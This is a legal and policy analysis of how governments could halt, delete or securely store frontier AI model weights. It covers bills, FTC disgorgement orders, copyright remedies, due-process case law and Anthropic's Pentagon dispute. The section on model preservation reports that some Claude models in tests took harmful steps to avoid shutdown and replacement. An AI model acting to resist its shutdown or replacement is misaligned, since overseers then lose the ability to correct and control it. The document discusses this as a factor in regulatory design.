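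On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the Commission wanted to act, its next step would probably be to evaluate a model itself.

### When the weights are already public

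Neither a US order nor an EU recall can reach copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Marlow could only take down its download page, close its own service and stop issuing updates.

The FRONTIER Act would not bind most of the people who had downloaded the model. A website that hosts the official copy under an agreement with Marlow would probably be acting in concert with Marlow and would have to remove the copy once it knew of the order. A stranger who posts his own copy would not be acting in concert, since courts have generally read similar wording in injunctions to exclude people who act independently. The Secretary also could not issue a separate order against the stranger, because that power covers only developers that have trained, or begun training, a frontier model.

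The AI Kill Switch Act probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights, because it applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. The department must consider how companies release their weights when it updates its definitions, and it might try to include such a company.

An order is far more useful before the weights are published. Publishing weights counts as deployment under the FRONTIER Act, so the Secretary could forbid it and still let Marlow offer the model on its own servers, where Marlow can block dangerous requests. By the earlier formula, if a month's delay costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion in harm, halting makes sense even if the chance that the danger is real is as low as about 1 percent. The Secretary would still have to show that the risk was imminent, and would need to know that Marlow was about to publish.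 The bill should require developers to give notice before they release weights.

Governments cannot recall a model once its weights are published, but they can restrict who uses it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill that would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill would protect government networks if a model had a hidden flaw, but it would not stop a criminal from using their own copy to write malware.

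## Ordered deletion of model weights

A halt order stops people from using a model, but the developer keeps the weights and can run the model again once the order ends. A deletion order would permanently destroy the developer's copies. The US government has made several companies delete models, nearly always because the company had misused people's data. All of those models were far smaller than a frontier model. Neither House bill would let officials delete a frontier model for being dangerous, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve it.

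### How deletion differs from other measures

Suppose the Commerce Department is convinced that Marlow 4 can help a beginner make a virus. If the department orders a shutdown, Marlow takes the model off its servers but could put it back within hours.

A regulator that doesn't trust Marlow to leave the model off could require secure storage. Marlow would encrypt the weights, move them to a machine with no network connection and delete every other copy. If Marlow and the regulator each held half of the key, neither could decrypt the weights alone.

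The government could also take custody of the weights. That would stop Marlow from restarting the model in secret, but it would give officials a tool for making weapons or breaking into networks, and they might be tempted to use it.

After deletion, nobody holds the weights, and Marlow can get the model back only by training it again.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular training data while keeping the rest of the model. Marlow might use it to make Marlow 4 forget what it learned from virology papers. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the papers, which costs about as much as replacing a deleted model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but researchers have often recovered the supposedly lost knowledge with a little further training, and so could anyone who stole the weights.

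### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has the most experience with ordering deletion. Lawyers call this remedy model disgorgement or algorithmic disgorgement. *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) defines it as the destruction of algorithms and models built on unfairly or deceptively obtained data. Disgorgement ordinarily means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, and this remedy treats the model as the profit.

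In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete personal data collected through a Facebook app, along with any "algorithms or equations" that came from the data. The firm had ten days to comply and to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared the data with. But it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, so probably no one carried out the order.

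Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was able to comply with the deletion order it received in 2021. The FTC had accused it of using customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with face data from the app's users. The order went beyond the alleged wrongdoing, because it included models built on photos from users who had consented.

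Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep anything the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the law no longer required it to keep that material, it had 30 days to swear that it had deleted it. The FTC could demand records and interview employees who agreed to talk, but the order did not provide for a search of the company's computers.

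The company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The evidence is Paravision's own statement, although a false one would have been a crime.

In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data it had allegedly collected from children under 13 without parental consent, and delete any algorithms derived from that data, as Mondaq's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* reports. Mintz lists 2023 settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that included the same remedy. In 2024, the FTC required the antivirus company Avast to delete products and algorithms that its subsidiary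 had derived from customers' browsing records.

FTC officials described the remedy as a way to take away unfair gains. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (quoted in Gesser, Rubin and Gressel). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the Kurbo case, spoke of "ill-gotten data" (reported in The Quint's *Death to Algorithms*).

The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its face recognition system only because the company built it from photos it was not entitled to use. That reasoning does not apply to a dangerous model. Marlow may have obtained all of its data for Marlow 4 lawfully and still have built a model that helps people make a virus.

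The Rite Aid case comes closest to being about danger. The FTC said that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that employees had followed or confronted them. But the FTC dealt with that danger mainly by banning Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images the system had collected and the algorithms built from them.

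*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the FTC might go further by treating the release of a model developed without proper safety practices as an "unfair" business practice, then seeking a settlement in which the developer deletes the model. The FTC would have to show that the practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh that injury. The memo notes that commentators consider this an awkward tool for risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled.

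A frontier developer would also be more likely to contest a deletion order. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, so these orders are weak evidence that the FTC could force deletion on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

### Destruction under copyright law

Section 503 of the Copyright Act separately allows a court that finds infringement to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them. The statute's examples of these articles are objects such as plates, molds and film negatives. A court can also impound the copies while the case is pending.

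When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. The newspaper would have to prove that the training infringed its copyrights and that the weights are themselves copies, or objects that can be used to make copies. Its best evidence is GPT-4's alleged ability to reproduce long passages of its articles with little prompting. Even if the newspaper proved both points, the judge could refuse, because the Copyright Act provides that a court "may" order destruction.

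Courts abroad also disagree about whether weights count as copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used in training. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorized.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete its models. The judge had already held that the training itself was fair use, so the authors had little basis for demanding their deletion.

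Copyright owners also have less reason than a safety regulator to insist on destruction, because they can accept money instead, which a regulator worried about a virus can't do. Damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and the Institute for Law and AI memo calculates that a developer that trained on more than 100,000 pirated books could owe over $15 billion. A publisher can give up a claim for deletion in exchange for some of that money, or for license fees that continue only if the model is kept.

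### What the licensing bills say about weights

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order can't require a developer to delete model weights, but the bill doesn't require the developer to preserve them either. The largest developers would have to keep audit reports and supporting materials for five years, but those materials might not include the model. Marlow could therefore delete Marlow 4 during a suspension, perhaps to keep embarrassing evidence from its critics, unless another law required it to keep the weights.

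Weights can be dangerous even when nobody is using them, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its development, use and deployment. But the section on emergency orders leaves storage out. If Marlow shut down Marlow 4 and kept the weights on a badly protected server that foreign hackers were trying to enter, the risk would meet the definition, yet the Secretary might have no activity to suspend. Adding storage to that section would let the Secretary order Marlow to secure the weights without having to order their deletion.

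The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve both weights and telemetry (records of how the system operated), even if an order only cuts off one account. The duty has no end date or security standard, so a company could comply by leaving the weights on an ordinary server.

The duty to preserve also starts late, because it begins only when the department issues an order and the company has 15 days to report an incident. Before the order, a company that wanted to hide what its model had done could delete the weights, though it would risk breaking other laws on destroying evidence. The duty should begin when the company learns of the incident.

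The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill comes closer to requiring deletion, because one of the permits that thezvi describes covers possession of the weights. If the agency revoked that permit, Marlow could not lawfully keep the file, even in storage, and would have to delete it or give it to someone with a permit. If Marlow lost only its deployment permit, it could keep the weights. The emergency power to seize weights would allow government custody, but whether officials could then destroy them would probably depend on the bill's catch-all clause.

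### The case for deletion

Supporters of deletion can point out that the weights are what make a model usable. Thieves who copied Marlow 4 after Marlow had stopped using it could run it as easily as if they had copied it while Marlow had a million customers. The company would also have less reason to guard a model that earned nothing.

A suspended model can also return to use. Marlow's engineers could restart it secretly, or a new Secretary friendlier to the company could let a FRONTIER Act order lapse. If Marlow went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the model, the company's most valuable asset. The order would bind the buyer, but it would not ensure that anyone guarded the weights during the sale.

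The argument needs two further premises that are harder to accept. Marlow's copies must be the only ones, or at least the ones most likely to cause harm. If thieves already have the weights, deleting Marlow's copy doesn't stop them from using the model, and it deprives defenders of the model they would use to find out what the thieves can do. The danger must also be one that Marlow can't fix with reasonable effort. If Marlow could add a reliable filter in two weeks and keep the file secure, a suspension would remove the danger without destroying a product that millions of people use.

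The case for deleting a model's weights is strongest when nobody knows how to make the model safe, thieves have not yet copied it, and its owner can't or won't protect it. One example would be a model with strong weapons capabilities whose developer has gone bankrupt.

### A mistaken order

Suppose Commerce, under a future law that allows it, orders Marlow to delete Marlow 4 because of the university lab's report. On day 120 the lab discovers that it tested the wrong model and withdraws its finding.

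If Commerce had ordered secure storage instead of deletion, Marlow could load the weights and reopen within a day. If a guarded room and its staff cost $2 million a year, 120 days of storage would cost about $660,000.

After deletion, Marlow has to train the model again. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million, so that figure is a reasonable minimum for the cost of chips. If training takes 90 days, as in the earlier example, and testing and adjustment take another 30, Marlow loses $20 million a day for 120 days before it can reopen.

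| Cost after a mistaken finding | Locked storage | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights for 120 days | $0.7 million | none |
| Computing power to train again | none | $100 million |
| Sales lost after day 120 | $20 million (1 day) | $2.4 billion (120 days) |
| Total | about $21 million | $2.5 billion |

The table leaves out the sales Marlow lost before day 120 because they are the same in both cases. Deletion costs about $2.5 billion more when the finding is wrong.

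It could still be worth that price if the danger were large enough. Let p again be the chance that the danger is real and H the possible harm, and let s be the chance that somebody steals or secretly restarts the stored weights and causes that harm. Deletion makes sense if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × $2.5 billion

With p at 90 percent, the right-hand side is $250 million. If H is $1 billion, s would have to be above 28 percent, which is hard to believe for an encrypted file on an offline machine. If H is $100 billion, s only has to exceed about 0.3 percent, and an official might well doubt that any vault can keep it below that.

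If Marlow could have repaired the model, its loss from deletion counts even when the finding is right, as in the earlier formula. The threshold for a $100 billion harm then rises to about 2.8 percent. For a $1 billion harm, deletion would cost more than it saved even if theft were certain.

Lost sales overstate the harm to the public, however. If only the $100 million for chips counted, the original threshold for a $1 billion harm would fall from 28 percent to about 1 percent. But a regulator worried about theft could first spend another $10 million a year on guards and better equipment. That is far less than either figure, so officials should try it before deletion.

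### Evidence, retraining and promises to preserve

Deletion also destroys the best evidence about whether the order was right. Marlow's lawyers would want independent experts to repeat the lab's test, and the victims of an incident might need the model to prove their case against Marlow. If a court later ruled for Marlow, perhaps on the ground that the government had taken its property, it could award money but could not restore the weights. Everalbum's order avoided this problem because the company agreed to it and waived its right to challenge it in court. In a disputed case, an exception for evidence like the one in Everalbum's order would have to cover the model itself, so the regulator would still end up supervising a stored copy.

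The developer may also train the model again. A law blog post on the Everalbum order, carried by LexBlog, argued that large companies could absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild them in days or weeks. That was true of models that cost thousands or a few million dollars to train. Retraining a frontier model would take months, so deletion would hurt its developer more, but Marlow would still have its data, code and engineers.

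The FTC's approach allows retraining, since a company that builds a new model from lawful data has done what the FTC wanted. When a model is deleted because it is dangerous, retraining defeats the purpose, because the same data would probably produce the same dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act's rules on modified and derived models would not prevent this, because Marlow could train the new model from scratch on the original data. A deletion order would therefore need to come with a restriction on training a replacement.

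Some developers have promised to keep their old models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited safety, because some Claude models in tests had taken harmful steps to avoid being shut down and replaced. Such a promise doesn't override the law, and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude makes an exception for legal requirements. But if models behave worse when they expect to be destroyed, a policy of deletion could make them harder to control. Secure storage would pose less of this risk.

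### Proving that no copy survives

Nobody can prove by inspecting Marlow's computers that no copy of Marlow 4 exists elsewhere. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the file is two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a credit card. Marlow also runs many copies at once, cloud companies hold others, and engineers may have forgotten versions they saved for experiments.

An inspector can search for copies of the weights by their digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. This finds exact copies on the machines the inspector can reach, but it misses a copy in which someone has changed even one weight, because the changed file has a different fingerprint.

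The existing orders therefore rely largely on people's fear of being caught lying. Whoever signed Everalbum's sworn statement could have been prosecuted if it was false, and an employee who knew of a hidden copy could have reported it. A duty like Cambridge Analytica's, to name everyone who had received its data, would also be useful for weights, because a regulator could check with each recipient. The AI Kill Switch Act's inspections would be a stronger check, although the department would use them to verify shutdowns rather than deletion.

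Marlow could make deletion much easier to prove by preparing before any order. If it encrypts the weights as soon as training ends and keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This would not affect copies that someone had already decrypted, so Marlow would also need a register of every machine that had ever loaded the weights. A licensing law could make both the encryption and the register conditions of permission to train. Storing the weights securely instead of deleting them would require the same register, because a hidden copy would defeat either measure.

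## Hearings, appeals and judicial review

Anthropic got its models back in June by reaching terms with the Commerce Department, and no judge ruled on the order. A developer that can't reach terms has to challenge the order. The power that officials used determines who hears the challenge, how soon they must hear it and how closely they examine the evidence.

### The default rule for licenses

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give a license holder notice and a chance to comply before it opens proceedings to withdraw the license. The notice must set out in writing the facts or conduct that may justify withdrawal. If an inspector reported an unencrypted copy of Marlow's weights, Marlow could show that the inspector was mistaken, or admit the breach and encrypt the copy.

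The exceptions for willful conduct and for public health, interest or safety are both broad. Courts have treated careless disregard of a rule as willful. Nearly every dispute over a frontier model would involve public safety in some way, so a regulator could easily overuse the safety exception. A licensing law could prevent that by requiring the regulator to give a written reason each time it uses the exception.

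Section 558(c) is hard to apply when a developer has broken no rule. Suppose researchers discover that Marlow 4 can help make a virus, but Marlow's license has no condition about biology. Marlow would have no violation to correct, so the agency would have to rely on the safety exception, or add a condition to the license and give Marlow time to meet it.

The section also doesn't guarantee a trial-like hearing. Courts have generally looked to the licensing statute to decide whether one is required. If Congress calls for a hearing "on the record", the Administrative Procedure Act requires formal procedures, including cross-examination where it is needed to establish the facts and usually a judge with some independence from the agency. Otherwise the agency may be able to decide based on written submissions. Congress should specify which process it wants for frontier models, because cross-examining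 the scientists behind a disputed test could matter a great deal.

Developers would not need a license under the FRONTIER Act, so an emergency order would not withdraw one. Section 558(c) therefore probably would not protect developers, though it would protect the auditors licensed under the bill. If an AI company came to own a licensed auditor, Commerce would normally have to give the auditor time to separate from the company before revoking its license.

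### Suspending first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. A license that officials can withdraw only on stated grounds counts as property, so its holder is entitled to some kind of hearing. An applicant usually has a much weaker claim, because it has no license to lose. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at two organizations concerned with AI risk, favor requiring approval for dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), they consider the due process risk to such a law negligible but advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

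Courts decide how much process is due, and when, with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without holding a hearing first, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Judges weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

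These resemble the terms of the earlier formula for emergency halts. The private interest is part of C, the cost of a mistaken halt, and the government's interest is mostly H, the harm that a halt could prevent.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a mining operation at once if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The operators pointed to orders they said inspectors had issued by mistake. The Court replied that some errors occur in any regulatory program and that the procedure as a whole was fair.

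*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned a bank president whom regulators had suspended after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The statute could have made him wait 90 days for a decision after he asked for a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted this, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless, but warned that a long enough delay would violate the Constitution.

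The Supreme Court found a due process violation in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended a horse trainer's license for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The suspension itself was lawful, but state law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

### An overnight suspension of Marlow

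Suppose the regulator suspends Marlow's license because of the university lab's report. Marlow loses $20 million a day, or $800 million if a decision takes 40 days. That is a large private interest, but Marlow would survive, and courts have given more weight to a person's livelihood than to a company's revenue. The same order would be harder to defend against a startup with one product, which might not survive.

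The risk of error depends on the strength of the regulator's evidence. The lab's report is weaker than the indictment in *Mallen*, because one research group produced it and nobody has repeated the test. The regulator could strengthen its case by having a government laboratory repeat the test overnight, and could also guard against error by calling Marlow's engineers before issuing the order.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, a mistaken 30-day halt costs $600 million, and six hours of discussion would expose half of all mistakes. That call then saves $150 million on average. If a real danger would do $1 billion of harm spread evenly over the 30 days, waiting six hours costs about $4 million on average, so the regulator should call first. If it would do $100 billion of harm, waiting costs over $400 million, so the regulator should halt the model first. The savings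 and the cost of waiting are equal when the harm would be about $36 billion.

The government's interest is strongest when a suspension would stop the danger. Courts readily accept that preventing a man-made epidemic justifies acting quickly. But if anyone can download the same weights, a suspension does little for public safety, and Marlow could reasonably argue that it should have had a hearing first.

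A court would probably uphold the midnight suspension if Marlow got a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act allows at most 40 days between the order and the hearing decision, well under the 90 days allowed in *Mallen*, although a developer suspended under the bill may face a less well-founded accusation than the one in that case. The AI Kill Switch Act is more doubtful because it offers a written petition that the Secretary of Homeland Security can defeat by not replying, so a company's first real hearing might be in court.

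### The FRONTIER Act hearing

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce must prove at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order. The bill does not define the phrase. In federal rules for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. That is a lower standard than the usual civil one, which requires a fact to be more likely true than not.

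A low standard makes sense here because the Secretary is trying to prove a risk. For the virus, the Secretary would need a reasonable belief that Marlow 4 creates a material chance of a disaster, not that a disaster will probably happen. Under a stricter standard, the Secretary might have to leave a model running despite a 30 percent chance that it could help kill thousands of people. However, a single credible but mistaken test could be enough to meet the low standard.

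The Secretary must give the developer any technical assessment and "all information on which the Secretary relied". This would be an improvement for Anthropic, which by its own account received only verbal evidence in June. The bill lets the Secretary send classified material to Congress in an annex, but it makes no exception for classified material at the hearing. If Commerce acted on an intelligence report that spies were using Marlow 4, it would have to show Marlow the report or defend the order without it. Courts might find a compromise, such as letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the report.

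The bill is much vaguer about the hearing itself. It doesn't mention witnesses or cross-examination. The Secretary may appoint someone to conduct the hearing, but that person doesn't have to be independent of the department, so the official who issued the order could in effect judge it.

Winning the hearing might not help Marlow much either. A provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, whichever side won. The Secretary may issue a final order once there has been a decision, and the bill does not require that decision to favor the government. A Secretary who lost on Tuesday could therefore issue a final order on Friday, though it would still need a written finding, and a judge would want to know what had changed since the hearing decision. If the developer wins, the bill should end the provisional order at once and forbid a final order without new evidence.

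### Going to court

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The bill makes an exception only for a claim that the section on emergency orders, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Before then, Marlow could argue that Congress had no right to create the power. It would have more trouble arguing that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticizing the president, because it would be challenging the order rather than the section.

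If the order lapsed after 45 days with no final order, the retaliation claim might never reach a judge. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to read statutes as keeping a claim out of court entirely. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), it let a former CIA employee bring constitutional claims over his dismissal because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Drafters could settle this by adding "or an order issued under it" to the exception.

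After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for a ruling. Any appeal must be filed with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 30 days of the judgment. Both courts must move as fast as they can.

The judge may overturn a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Judges check whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision sensibly. They do not decide for themselves whether Marlow 4 is dangerous. They tend to defer to an agency on scientific questions, but much less on what a law means, especially since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024. Marlow would therefore do better arguing that a rival's free model makes Marlow 4's help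 "publicly available" than arguing that the university's test was flawed.

Suing would not automatically stop the order. A court can suspend an order while it hears the case, which is called a stay. Judges usually grant a stay if the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and they also consider the public interest. The FRONTIER Act appears to be stricter, because it allows a stay "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful. A judge who had serious doubts about the order after a week, but no firm conclusion, might have to leave the model switched off.

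That could take up much of the final order's 90 days. If the order lapsed before judgment, the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide, although courts can still rule on short-lived orders that are likely to recur. If the Secretary renewed it, Marlow would have to challenge the renewal too.

Marlow also couldn't ignore a final order and challenge it later, because the bill forbids courts to reexamine final orders when the Attorney General sues to enforce them or collect a penalty. The Supreme Court upheld a similar bar on challenging wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), where the defendants had had another way to challenge the rules. A criminal case over a provisional order that never became final would be different, since the defendant would have had no chance of ordinary review. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that the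 government can't base a criminal conviction on an administrative order that the defendant had no meaningful chance to challenge in court.

### The exclusivity clause

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only lawful way, even for the President, to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would cover any action whose "purpose or effect" is to suspend, restrict or put conditions on a developer's work, as long as the risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, even if there are other reasons. An order that breaks the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in the same Washington court.

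If this had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have argued that the export letter was really about the jailbreak. It could have quoted David Sacks's claim that the finding made a cyber weapon usable. Commerce would have pointed to the letter's stated reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence. A court would have had to decide why Commerce acted, and Anthropic would have needed internal documents that judges are often slow to order the government to produce.

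Commerce could also have avoided the clause more simply. The clause covers only risks that meet the bill's definition of catastrophic, so a Secretary could say that the jailbreak was serious but would never have caused $1 billion in damage. Export controls would then remain available, with no hearing and hardly any judicial review. The government would therefore face the strictest procedure when the danger was greatest. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any order that halts a model over public safety, if it also gave officials a proper procedure for lesser dangers.

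Congress has tried to make a procedure exclusive before. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was supposed to be the only way to conduct certain wiretaps inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration wiretapped without the required warrants. It argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this by authorizing military force, and that the President had his own constitutional power to do it. The FRONTIER Act tries to block the first argument by providing that no other law authorizes such an action unless it expressly refers to this section of the Act. No statute can fully block the second. But under Justice Robert Jackson's widely followed opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, so Marlow would have a strong case.

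The clause binds only federal officials. California could still try to create its own halt power, but the bill's separate limits on state law would prevent it from requiring developers to get state approval before release.

### What critics would change

Several groups that want stronger regulation think the power comes too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asks for tools to make companies close gaps "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants government standards that developers must meet and a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for pausing a model that breaks them or poses substantial risks. Either change would bring the bill closer to licensing. It would also make hearings easier, because a judge can decide more confidently whether a company met a written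 standard than whether a catastrophe is near.

Trahan's planned rewrite would partly do this by letting officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The same article describes a proposal by Rep. Pramila Jayapal for federal charters that companies would renew every 10 years. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. A company that lost a vote in Congress would have no agency decision to appeal, so a charter would offer the largest developers less protection than an ordinary license.

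People who fear misuse of these powers, as Adam Thierer does, have reason to want the opposite changes, probably starting with the 45 days in which no court can hear an ordinary challenge. A judge could review a provisional order within a week under a deferential standard. This wouldn't slow the first halt, since the order would stay in force until the judge ruled. An independent hearing officer would also help. These changes are compatible with what Fathom and ARI want, because a bill could give officials earlier powers along with quicker review.

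There has been little public debate on any of this. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November. No account of such a hearing has appeared.

### Free speech

A developer could argue that a license for a model is like a license to publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, as a form of scientific expression, but not its weights. They rely mainly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export licenses for an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which programmers read, as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to the machine-readable version. Weights are even less like something a person reads. The case ended without a binding precedent, so the question remains open.

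It is harder to decide whether the Constitution protects the text a model produces. Mark and Scher conclude that it probably protects what people create with a model, although the model itself has no speech rights. If so, closing Marlow 4 would take away a tool its customers use to write. The government's best answer is the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025. The Court assumed that free speech rules applied to a law that threatened to close an app with 170 million American users, but upheld the law because Congress was concerned with China's access to data rather than with what people posted.

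That argument works well for an order about hacking tools that a model runs by itself, but less well if the Secretary halts a model because of instructions it writes, since the objection is then to the content. Courts are very suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme that has procedural safeguards. But the usual safeguards, from the 1965 film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland*, include a prompt decision by a judge, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional order allows no ordinary review for up to 45 days. If a court decided that the order restrained speech because of its content, that delay would be the bill's weakest point.

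### Property and juries

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A temporary halt would rarely count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges look instead at the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the kind of action the government took. A company that trained Marlow 4 after Congress had authorized halts could hardly claim that a halt was unexpected.

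Seizing the weights, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would allow, is riskier for the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring growers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. The government may not owe compensation for destroying something dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made owners cut down cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards, and the Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. Even a successful takings claim would usually win the developer money rather than the return of its model.

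The jury objection comes from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a fund manager for fraud through an in-house judge, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue in federal court to collect the penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, so Marlow could have a jury. The jurors would decide only whether Marlow had disobeyed, because the court can't reexamine a final order. There is no right to a jury over the halt itself, because the right applies to cases about money damages and penalties, not to orders to stop doing something.

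### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

The best recent evidence of how judges treat action against a frontier developer comes from the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which is separate from the June export order. The Pentagon acted after the company refused to drop its limits on military use from a $200 million contract. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found Anthropic a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, including other federal agencies.

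Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. A federal judge in California ruled for the company on August 27. One statute defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that honestly enforcing a contract term did not fit that definition. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court then permanently enjoined the designation in that case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

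On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The second statute refers to a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but thought motive irrelevant. It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

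The two courts considered much the same conduct and reached opposite results, largely because the statutes are worded differently. The broad word "manipulate" gave the government more discretion than "adversary" did. The word "impending" in the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent risk is at least as flexible as "manipulate", and judges who defer on national security could let a Secretary interpret it very broadly.

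The ruling on procedure matters most for halt orders. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before the designation. According to its petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority excused the missing steps because following them "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If courts reasoned this way about the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who had already decided to halt a model could skip the required notice at little risk, because notice would not have changed the decision. The bill should provide that an order issued without the required notice is void, even if notice would not have changed the outcome.

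Review was also slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after the designation, longer than the 180 days the department had allowed for removing Claude. Anthropic has said that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A FRONTIER Act case should move faster, but the Pentagon case suggests that an order can do a lot of damage before a court rules on it.

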